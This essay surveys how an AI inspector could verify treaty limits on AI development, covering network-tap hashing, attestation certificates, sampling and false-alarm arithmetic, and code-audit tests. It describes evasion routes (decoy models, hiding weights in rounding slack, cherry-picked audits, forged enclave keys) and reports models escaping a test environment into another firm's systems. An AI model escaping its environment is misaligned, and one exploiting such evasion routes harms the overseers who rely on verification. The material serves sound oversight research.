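# What an AI inspector could verify about AI development beyond compute

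## What treaty inspectors would need to know that chip counts cannot tell them

AI verification means checking whether a company or state keeps to limits it has accepted on its AI development. The *developer*, a company or state project, must show that it complies to the *verifier*, such as a rival government or an international agency. A check begins with a *declaration*, in which the developer states which models, data, code and uses exist. The verifier then has to establish whether the declaration is true and whether the activities in it are permitted.

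Most verification proposals begin with computing hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and because data centres and their power supplies are visible physical infrastructure, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. But counting chips cannot show which experiments a laboratory ran on them. Nor can it verify limits on what a model can do, on the text it learned from or on later changes to it. One proposed answer is an *AI inspector*, an AI system that receives *privileged access* to non-public material (weights, code, data, logs, internal documents) and reports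 whether the developer kept an agreed rule.

### What the hardware shows

Hardware monitoring measures four things. The first is the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. The second is chip-hours. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the unexplained hours must be too few for a forbidden training run. The third is how hard the chips worked, which power meters estimate. The fourth is the data that passes between chips, which network taps intercept.

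In principle, a physical limit on a cable can separate training from use. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. To train such a model jointly with other groups, a group of 128 chips has to exchange gradients, the corrections that training applies to the model, at about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When the same group answers users' questions, it needs only about 85 kilobytes a second for the text, about 1.5 million times less. If better training methods cut the traffic ten-thousandfold, training would still need about 150 times more bandwidth than answering questions. A cap of one megabit a second on the cables would let the group answer questions but make joint training roughly a hundred times slower, even with that reduction. These figures are illustrative, and better methods of training over slow links would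 narrow the gap.

A chip count cannot distinguish between training runs that differ only in their data. Suppose two developers each train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for both. The first developer removed papers on nerve agents and pathogen engineering before training. The second kept them and replaced 1 percent of its ordinary web text with an archive of weapons research. Both runs use the same chips for the same hours, draw the same power and send the same volume of gradients. Both developers comply with a ceiling on compute, but only the first complies with a ban on weapons data, and none of these measurements would show an inspector which one that is.

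A tap that records the contents of the traffic, not only its volume, might capture that evidence, but someone would have to read it, and the developer will care who that is. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives three examples of claims that states might want proved: that certain chips only run models and never train them, that the model on those chips is one that passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification hardware and so has an interest in what hardware can do, yet only the first of its examples is the kind of claim that a cap on cable traffic could settle. The other two require someone to examine the model, the code or the data.

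### Rules about models, data and code

An agreement on AI might include terms other than a ceiling on compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, restates a range of policy goals as properties of models, data or code. "Data" covers a model's training data and its inputs and outputs in use, and "code" mainly means the model's architecture and the algorithm and settings used to train it.

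| Goal | A rule an agreement might contain | What an inspector would test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Test leading models regularly for risks to international security | Dangerous abilities and tendencies, at set intervals of training compute or benchmark score |
| | Apply safeguards in large-scale deployment | Filters on inputs, oversight checks on outputs |
| | Apply safeguards during development | Architecture, training data and code, in proportion to the risk |
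| | Halt work on a model while its risks are unmanageable | Existence of a stronger successor with a suspect training history; new output from the halted model |
| Transparency | Disclose all leading models, their training compute or their test results | Architecture and training data, from which compute follows; the models themselves |
| Benefit-sharing | Give other countries access to a named model | Whether the outputs come from that model, run on the intended input |
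| | Give other countries access to one's best model | The same, and whether it outperforms the developer's other models |
| Arms control | Restrict leading models specialised for military purposes | Limits on data, such as the use of weapons data |
| Norms of use | Respect wider norms, such as truthfulness or individual rights | Fine-tuning data and input filters that promote those norms |

Chip records bear directly on one entry here, the disclosure of training compute. They don't directly show whether a developer has halted work on a model, because the developer would keep using its chips for other models. The stronger evidence of a violation is a newer, more capable model that the halt should have prevented.

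On the military rule, Baker and colleagues warn that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses. Their methods cover activity on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. They cover a rule about 90 percent of a leading model's training data, but may not cover a rule about all of it, because a small amount of computing is enough to break that rule. The methods would not cover the 1 percent of weapons text in the example above.

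Baker and colleagues also divide the verifier's task into checking four claims: that the declared models and outputs were produced as the developer states, that they have the required properties, that the known data centres have no unexplained use, and that there are no hidden data centres. A developer that wants to cheat will violate whichever claim carries the lowest chance of detection, so verification is about as strong as its weakest check. An AI inspector works mainly on the second claim. Its verdict is of little use without evidence that the files it inspected are the ones the developer trained or ran (*binding*) and that nothing relevant exists outside the declaration (*completeness*).

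### What the inspector examines, and how far in it gets

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and a long training run produces many. *Post-training* means the changes a developer makes after the main run, for instance by fine-tuning the model on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour the developer prefers.

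Other terms come from computer security. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one digit of the file changes the hash. A developer that hands over the hash in advance has made a *commitment*, because it cannot swap the file later without detection. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a processor that hides its contents, even from the machine's owner, and can prove which program it is running with a signed statement called an *attestation*. Scher and Thiergart proposed using such hardware to hash a model's weights during a test and again in deployment, to show that the weights are the same, though they doubted that existing AI chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

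How much an inspector can learn depends on how much access it has. The most limited access is through the public interface, where anyone can type a question and read the reply. Baker and colleagues give three reasons why this is not enough. The inspector cannot examine models that a developer runs only in private, such as one behind a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign. A dishonest developer might recognise the inspector's questions and route them to a safer model. And if a model helps with something dangerous, the inspector cannot tell from its replies whether its safeguards were too weak from the start or somebody trained them away afterwards.

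An inspector who has the weights can do much more. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) lists the methods evaluators use with this access: reading the model's internal signals as it works, altering those signals to see what changes, measuring the probability it gives to each token, and repeating a test offline with an identical result. The developer worries that its weights will leak, and the evaluator worries that its test questions will end up in the next model's training data. Secure environments can hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, but *Double Blind Evals* reports only a very small trial, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of test data in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that the secure auditing infrastructure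 in place falls short of what is possible.

Training records (datasets, code, logs and the series of checkpoints) go further, because they contain evidence of how the model was developed. The deepest level adds access to staff and internal documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not question the model involved or access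 the infrastructure data directly. So even evaluators working inside a company that has agreed to the visit may see only what it shows them.

### Why a machine

People carried out both of those assessments, and the companies could choose people they trusted. That is much harder between rival states. A serious test of a model may take repeated experiments on the weights, including fine-tuning to bring out abilities the model does not show by default, and a government will hesitate to let a foreign official do that. Scher and Thiergart suggested in November 2024 that the two sides might jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust to carry out the procedure. A program can reveal less than a human inspector, who would remember a rival's training code after reading it. It can go through the same code and output only "compliant" or "non-compliant", after which both sides can erase the program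 and its notes.

Scher and Thiergart say the system must be competent, trustworthy and robust against adversaries. They guess that meeting these conditions will take one to four years, and warn that a system capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy. They also want better resistance to *jailbreaks*, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. That seems to me the most difficult condition for an AI inspector, since the developer wrote nearly every file it will read.

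The other reason to use an AI inspector is the volume of material. The OpenAI incident left so much that the investigators gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues note were often unreliable. Proposals from 2026 are more modest than the evaluations bot. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) sets out a research programme for "Inspector" algorithms that would judge whether an AI system obeys the law. Existing ones read text, such as technical documentation, transparency reports or logs, and the paper leaves for future work an Inspector that examines models, datasets and documents together. It also lists proving that the inputs are genuine as an open problem, which matters because an inspector can reason correctly from a forged log and still reach the wrong verdict.

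### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have no agreement that provides for such an inspector. They do have a dialogue, which began with the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

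On 28 July some 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories include chief scientists and cofounders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Clark in *Import AI 467*, which reprints the text. They warn that automated AI research could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but do not ask for a slowdown now.

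The official response has been cool. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In a post the report also discusses, China's state broadcaster demanded that Washington first prove its rules bind American companies and open those companies to third-party audits. Each side doubts that the other's developers would comply, and verification is meant to settle that doubt.

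Trump and Xi's September summit produced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By November, Bessent expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules and Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to Bessent, they did agree that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Counting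 chips would not help anyone check that promise, because it concerns how armed forces make decisions.

Five days later, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers published the paper closest to this subject, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how AI governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims, and distinguishes three complementary approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by these labels, an AI inspector is a form of oversight, but it needs hashes, attestations and monitored hardware to be sure of what it is reading. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

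### A kept rule and a smaller risk

Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could know for certain that a model's training stayed under a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a set mark on a test of dangerous abilities, and still need a separate analysis to learn whether either fact made anyone safer. Scher and Thiergart concede this about their own central example, limits on training compute. They use these limits as a stand-in because they think the better rule, approving each project based on a reasoned case that it is safe, is too hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood.

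For example, an inspector might correctly confirm that a developer kept every paper on nerve agents out of its model's training data. If the model can search the web, it may find those papers anyway, and a strong enough model might work out part of their contents from ordinary chemistry. The inspector would still be right to find the developer compliant. Whether the rule should also have covered the search tool is a question for the people who drafted it.

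## Tying the inspected files to the system that actually ran

Suppose a developer trains two models, one with the nerve-agent papers and one without, and its staff use only the first. When the inspector arrives, the developer hands over the genuine weights, dataset and logs of the second. The inspector finds no nerve-agent papers and correctly reports that the files comply with the rule. A more skilled inspector would reach the same verdict, because nothing in those files points to the other model. The inspector lacks binding, a way to confirm that the files belong to the model the staff use.

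A commitment made in advance solves only part of the problem, because a developer who plans ahead can commit to the clean model's files on the first day. To prevent this, the commitment has to be generated from the computation as it runs, by equipment that the developer cannot secretly adjust. Two designs from 2026 attempt this. One hashes the data travelling over a data centre's cables, and the other uses trusted execution environments.

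### Recording the traffic and opening a sample

The cable design comes from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft. It assumes that the developer is a government acting together with all its companies, and that the verifier is a similar, rival bloc that would like to steal the model's weights. Neither side trusts a chip that the other made. Cankaya therefore keeps the recording device very simple and leaves the judging to a later stage, which examines only a small random part of the record. The procedure for one user request runs as follows.

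1. The request enters a group of servers over a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A *network tap*, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it, hashes the contents a few packets at a time. It does not interpret them, and it runs no software that an attacker could alter.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier over optical fibre. A splitter, which is little more than strands of glass fused together, sends the developer an identical copy. The developer computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and so confirms that nothing else went out.
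3. The developer keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
5. The developer loads that data into a secure evaluation environment, a small set of isolated computers inside its own building. The developer, the verifier and a third party each rely on a different machine there. Each machine recomputes the hashes and compares the data with the manifest.
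6. The machines re-run the computation, to confirm that the declared model produced the recorded answer.
7. An AI inspector reads the data and judges whether it breaks a rule.
8. The machines compare their verdicts. A result leaves the environment only if they agree, and it can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

A failed check can mean different things. The developer fails outright if it cannot produce the data behind a hash, or produces data that gives a different hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, the developer may have lied about the model, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the machines' results differ from one another, the check gives no result and the two sides have to investigate, though Cankaya does not specify how.

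The developer has to commit to hashes of its records before it knows which records the verifier will open or which AI inspector will read them. As long as the agreement requires the developer to keep the data, the verifier can check it against the old hashes and inspect it again with newer software, so any disguise also has to fool inspectors built later.

How well the taps can tie the inspected files to the system that ran depends on where they are placed. A tap on the cables that leave the building records the questions, answers and files that go in and out. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that such taps would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre. But the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building. Taps on those internal links would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data centre's price,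 and would probably record random samples because the traffic is too heavy to capture in full. Baker and colleagues also propose random sampling, with a tap on every AI chip or every server, and expect that tapping a chip's connection to its own memory would be very difficult. Tying an answer to a model will probably be easier than tying a model to its training run, because the second also requires replaying some of the training.

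A tap at the edge of the building makes the results of a secret computation hard to get out, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), but it does not stop the computation either. Their paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, presents a design for such a device. The largest gap they found is in the model's own answers. These are checked by re-running the model, and rounding can make the re-run differ slightly from the original. The check therefore has to tolerate small deviations, which a developer can use to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the developer controls every answer. Exact re-runs would close most of the gap.

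### How many records to open

In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. The verifier can open only a tiny fraction of those requests, but the number it needs to open does not depend on the total.

Let f be the fraction of records that break the rule. A record drawn at random is innocent with probability 1 − f. If the verifier makes n independent draws, all of them are innocent with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of catching at least one violation is therefore

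1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 1 percent and n = 300, (1 − f)ⁿ is about 0.049, so the verifier catches a violation about 95 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95 percent takes 3/f draws. Cankaya gives these values:

| Records opened | Chance of a catch if 1% break the rule | Chance of a catch if 0.1% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
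| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

A clean sample limits the share of records that could be bad, but there could still be many of them. If one request in a million breaks the rule, the fleet handles 17,000 forbidden requests a day, and a sample of 300 has a 0.03 percent chance of including one. Sampling therefore suits a rule against running an unapproved model on a large scale, but not a rule that a single conversation can break, such as a ban on helping someone make a nerve agent.

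The formula assumes that the draws are random, so neither side may choose them alone. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip procedure elsewhere in their device that would also work here. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a fixed rule combines them. The division of the traffic into records also matters, and a reader of the working draft objected that the developer seems to control it. With that control, a developer could make f tiny by packing a whole day's forbidden work into one record. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a fixed scheme but lists the choice of scheme as an open question.

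The developer must also have fixed the records before the draw. The taps' hashes ensure this for all traffic that passes through them, but not for work in a building without taps, which is a completeness question.

The last assumption is that the inspector recognises every violation it reads. If it recognises only a share d of them, the probability of catching at least one in n draws falls to 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ, where f is the share of records that contain a violation. With f at 1 percent and d at 50 percent, 300 draws catch a violation only 78 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that the inspector's misses are independent. If the developer finds a disguise that the inspector never sees through, d is zero for the disguised records and more draws do not help.

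False alarms may do as much damage. By the same formula, an inspector that flags 1 percent of innocent records will raise at least one alarm in 95 percent of its 300-record audits of a completely honest developer. Two readers of the draft raised this problem, and one added that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to dismiss them. The objection is serious because Cankaya's argument for deterrence, that a state which wants to cheat in secret loses as soon as the verifier catches it once, holds only if an alarm usually means cheating. Cankaya accepts that a mismatch does not reveal its cause, and calls for tests to identify the typical false alarms and for an agreed procedure for step-by-step disclosure, but the draft does not work out either one.

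### Linking source code, program and verdict

The other design starts from an attestation signed by a trusted execution environment. The attestation contains a *measurement*, a hash of the program that the hardware has loaded, which the verifier compares with the value it expects. The verifier can work out the expected value itself if the program is public, but the developer has to supply it if the program is secret. In that case, a match shows only that the running program is the one the developer named, and that program might still contain a back door.

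*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) closes this gap with two certificates. A *builder* turns the source code into a finished program, and an *auditor* examines the same source code. Both run inside trusted execution environments and are open to public inspection, so the verifier can compute their measurements.

| Symbol | Meaning | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| S | The source code | Its hash, h_S |
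| Conf_Bld | The settings of the build | Its hash, h_Conf_Bld |
| B | The finished program | Its measurement, m_B |
| Conf_Aud | The settings of the audit, such as test rules or an AI auditor's prompts | All of it |
| Aux | Private supporting material, such as a formal proof | Its hash, h_Aux |
| Verdict | The results of the audit | All of it |

The build certificate covers the list d_Bld = (h_S, h_Conf_Bld, m_B). The audit certificate covers the list d_Aud = (h_S, h_Conf_Bld, h_Aux, Conf_Aud, Verdict). For each certificate, the hardware signs an attestation (R_Bld or R_Aud) that contains the hash of the list.

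The developer has the code built and audited, installs the program B and sends both certificates to the verifier, who then makes four checks in order:

1. The verifier obtains a signed measurement, m, from the system that is running.
2. It checks the hardware's signature on R_Bld, confirms that the measurement in it is that of the public builder, and confirms that the attested data equal the hash of d_Bld.
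3. It does the same for R_Aud, with the public auditor and d_Aud.
4. It confirms that h_S and h_Conf_Bld are identical in the two lists, and that m_B equals m.

If a developer tampers with the auditor, the auditor's measurement changes and the third check fails. If the developer submits a good audit of different source code, the two values of h_S differ. If it installs a program other than the one it built, m does not match m_B.

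An AI inspector fits into this scheme with little change, since Conf_Aud can hold its instructions and Verdict can hold its answer. The scheme also works for a model's weights. In that case, S is the weights file, no builder is needed, and a public server program hashes the weights as it loads them. But without a builder, the certificate doesn't show where the weights came from. It can tie a test score to the model in use, but checking a rule about training data requires a further link from the data to the weights.

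*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system that links a test score to the model in use. The model's owner and the auditor each load encrypted material into a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. When someone later asks the model a question, the hardware signs a statement that ties the question and answer to that model and score. A developer that swapped in a different model could not produce this statement.

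The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud at 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable graphics processors could reduce the extra cost to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and its accuracy on a test of general knowledge was 51.4 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model. Their system can certify that a compressed copy comes from a particular original, but the two may behave differently, and a developer could look for an original whose dangerous abilities disappear under compression.

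### Showing only the good audits

A developer can run many audits and present only the favourable ones, which Imamura calls *selective disclosure*. A valid certificate shows that one audit, with certain settings, gave a certain result, but other audits may have failed. If an AI inspector's answers vary from run to run, the developer may be able to get a favourable result by repeating an audit with the same settings. For example, if the inspector wrongly clears a forbidden program 5 percent of the time, a developer that repeats the audit 50 times has a 92 percent chance of obtaining at least one clean certificate.

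Imamura proposes that the verifier prescribe the audit settings in advance and reject certificates that show any others. This prevents the developer from searching for a lenient prompt or a short test. If the inspector's answers vary between runs, the settings would also have to fix either the source of randomness or the number of runs and the rule for combining their results. Even then, the developer could change the source code's hash by adding a blank line and try again.

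A public log of all audits, including the failed ones, would expose repeated attempts in the official environment but not rehearsals elsewhere. Because Imamura's auditor and its settings are public, a developer can run the same audit on its own machines as often as it likes and submit the code only once it passes. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues keep the test code and data secret from the developer. The developer then has to let a program it has never seen run on its weights, and trust the environment to release only one overall result. A company might accept that from its own regulator, but a government is much less likely to accept it from a rival.

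### Which parts exist

The cable design uses some well-established equipment. The German stock exchange records its trading traffic with 60 commercial devices, and other researchers have built a switch that removes hidden signals from packets at high speed, though only for cases where one party trusts the switch. The combined device that Cankaya and colleagues propose exists as a specification and a slow software simulation. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The evaluation environment, where the AI inspector would work, is still a proposal. Its nearest precedents are nuclear arms control systems that examine a warhead's radiation and release only a yes or a no.

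Imamura's prototype covers one part of the certificate scheme, without the builder or the final matching of hashes. It runs a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that looks for security flaws, on a Python script inside an Intel processor's trusted execution environment, and produces a signed certificate of the result. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that the technical tools were not ready to deploy.

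The certificates also have a weakness that better software cannot fix. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers used equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to probe the memory of current trusted execution environments and extract their signing keys. A developer with such a key could forge both of Imamura's certificates. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party with no reason to cheat, such as a cloud provider, host the machines. That may be enough for a company and its regulator, but it is hard to think of a host that both the United States and China would consider neutral. Cankaya also doubts that either state would trust commercial chip makers to resist a foreign government, or even their own. For a treaty, guarded cables and glass splitters look more suitable than the certificates, although the certificates are further developed.

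Cryptography may eventually replace some of this equipment. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took about 13 minutes on one graphics processor to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one processor could complete about a hundred sampled checks a day. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for work as heavy as building software or auditing code with AI.

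Even an instant proof would show only that the data behind a certain hash have a certain property. The verifier would still need a tap on a guarded cable or a key inside a processor to know that the hash came from the developer's machines, so checks on data, code and models do not replace hardware monitoring. Before the AI inspector reads any files, a person has to walk through the data centre to make sure that no cable bypasses the tap.

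## How an AI inspector questions private records and how often it errs

Once the verifier knows it has the right files, something has to read them. Ordinary software can check an exact property, such as whether two hashes match, but answering "does this code contain the safeguards the developer declared?" requires understanding what the code does. Researchers at Google proposed in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) that a capable language model could read private material on behalf of two parties who distrust each other. The model would keep no memory between tasks, and fixed limits would control its inputs and outputs. Rowstron built a version for auditing code and tested it on real software in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026).

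### Three agents and a signed transcript

Rowstron divides the work among three AI agents. One works for the verifier and plans the questions. Another works for the developer and hands over files on request. The third is the inspector. Its published code runs inside a trusted execution environment, and both sides receive an attestation.

1. The developer's agent issues a signed ticket that limits the audit, for example to 40 questions and 50 file requests per question.
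2. It hashes every file, lists the hashes and then hashes the list. This last value, the *corpus hash*, commits the developer to the whole collection before the questions begin.
3. The verifier's agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones, and chooses each in the light of the previous answer.
4. The inspector looks for the answer with three tools, which list files, read a file or search the collection. It hashes each file it receives and stops the audit if the hash differs from the one on the list.
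5. The inspector answers true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter blocks any other output, and the verifier gets no explanation.
6. The developer's agent and the inspector both sign the record of what passed between them.

The record is a chain of hashes. It starts from the corpus hash and the ticket, and each exchange adds a link:

H₀ = hash(corpus hash, ticket)

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the inspector's i-th request and aᵢ is the response. Altering one exchange changes every later value, so neither side can rewrite the history. The verifier receives a short certificate for each answer. Only the developer can decrypt the full transcript, which includes the inspector's reasoning.

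The limit on questions protects the developer by capping how much the answers can reveal. Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits, and 40 answers carry at most 80. That is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, though four such sessions would be enough if the limit reset each time. Many valuable secrets are also much smaller than a key. For example, whether the developer uses a certain training method is a single bit. Rowstron suggests that the developer could approve each question in advance, which would protect such secrets better than a cap.

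Checks with two formal verification tools confirmed that the protocol accurately records what the inspector read, but could not establish whether the inspector understood it.

### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron chose 21 computer science papers with public code and treated the code as private. The verifier's agent received each paper and five questions, and summarized the inspector's answers to each question in one word. Rowstron then repeated the audits with a wrong paper, drawn at random from the same 21. The answers to the first two questions should then have changed to "no". The other three questions do not mention the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same.

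| Question | Right paper | Wrong paper | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | As intended |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results come from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | As intended |
| Does the code seem complete, would it compile, and is there evidence of testing? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 of 21 |
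| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 of 21 |
| Is all the cryptography implemented correctly? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 of 21 |

The system rejected all 21 wrong pairings on both factual questions. That is encouraging, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as about 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The wrong pairings were also easy to reject. A random draw may pair a program for streaming video with a paper about computer memory, whereas a developer who wanted to cheat would submit code that differs from its declaration in a few places.

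On the right pairings, five of the 42 factual answers were unexpected. The code for ALPS, a scheduling system, lacked the operating system changes it needs to work. FwdLLM, a method for training models on phones, came without the phone software. StreamBox failed both questions because its central components were missing. Rowstron looked into the unexpected answers and thought they seemed correct.

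The fifth case, Sarathi-Serve, is less clear. The system found no experiment scripts in the files, but the paper directs readers to a different branch of the repository for them. The "no" was therefore right about the files but possibly unfair to the researchers. In explaining that answer, the system also reported that its searches for the paper's central algorithm found nothing, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier "yes" when asked whether the same code implements the paper.

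Eighteen answers to the last three questions changed between runs. Rowstron reports this as less than 20 percent, which is correct for all 105 answers. But only 63 of those answers should have stayed the same, and 18 of them, or 29 percent, changed. Only six of the 21 codebases received the same three answers both times. Rowstron regards the changed answers as borderline cases, and many of them probably were, but StreamBox was not. The system passed it as complete in the first run, and a second tool later found that its source files were empty skeletons.

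That second tool was Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant with full access to the code and papers. It disputed 11 of the 105 answers or the evidence for them, all on the last three questions. For one project, bpftime, it found none of the insecure home-made cryptography that the system had reported. Its agreement on the factual questions is weaker support than it appears, because both systems relied on Google's Gemini models and Gemini CLI could see the verdicts it was checking. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand, so the experiment does not give a full error rate.

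The prototype also fell short of the design in two ways. The test computer's processor lacked suitable secure hardware, so Rowstron emulated it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which read the code, ran on Google's servers, so parts of the "private" code left the secure environment. A company might accept that under an existing contract with Google, but a Chinese state laboratory would not. The design allows a small open model to run inside the secure hardware instead, but the experiments did not test how well one would perform.

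Larger models may now run inside secure hardware too. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, note that the major cloud providers offer secure hardware with graphics processors, which makes this practical. They also found that the hardware alone does not keep material private, because a model can repeat or paraphrase it in its answers. Rowstron's limit of four permitted answers largely avoids this problem. But Duddu and He assume that the chip's manufacturer is trustworthy and exclude indirect attacks on the hardware, so the doubts about using it between rival states remain.

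### Mismatches that are harder to see

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) offers a better measure of how much an AI reader misses. It uses 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code that other researchers reported after trying to use or reproduce the work. In one, the paper describes a step that transforms a model's internal signals, but the code first squeezes two of the values into the range from 0 to 1. The best of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 percent of the discrepancies.

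In a treaty inspection, the developer's declaration would take the place of the paper. The models were best at detecting that the code lacked a step the paper described, and worst at detecting important code the paper never mentioned, which is how an undeclared activity would appear. They also did worse on longer material. The median paper and codebase together totaled about 57,000 tokens, and a leading AI developer's code would be many times that.

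Later systems do better. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same discrepancies, and it found 58.7 percent. Liu and colleagues then tested a team of agents, some starting from each paper and others from its code. A simple version of the team found 75 percent, but about a quarter of its reports were wrong. When the agents also questioned each other's readings and discarded trivial findings, the team found 80.4 percent, and 93.7 percent of its reports were right. The two papers used different models to score the answers, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement within a year is large and will probably continue. The best system still missed about one in five discrepancies, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

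Liu and colleagues also ran their system on 20 recent papers from leading conferences. It reported 45 real discrepancies and three false ones, so honest researchers had published code that differed from their own descriptions more than twice per paper on average. If a treaty treated every mismatch between code and declaration as a violation, nearly every honest developer would be in breach, so the treaty has to state which differences matter.

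### What an alarm is worth

False alarms become a serious problem when violations are rare. Suppose an inspector makes 1,000 checks and 1 percent of them involve a real violation. Suppose also that it detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Compliant | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

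The inspector raises about 59 alarms, and only 9 of them are real. If p is the share of checks that involve a violation, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

which here comes to about 15 percent. Better detection hardly helps. Even an inspector that caught every violation would raise the figure only to 17 percent. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, it would rise to 65 percent.

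A false-alarm rate of 5 percent may be optimistic. The three false reports from Liu and colleagues' system could have affected as many as three of the 20 codebases, or 15 percent. The 93.7 percent accuracy of its reports also does not carry over to a treaty, because every codebase in the test contained at least one known discrepancy. If most developers complied with the treaty, the system would have fewer real problems to find but just as many chances to report false ones.

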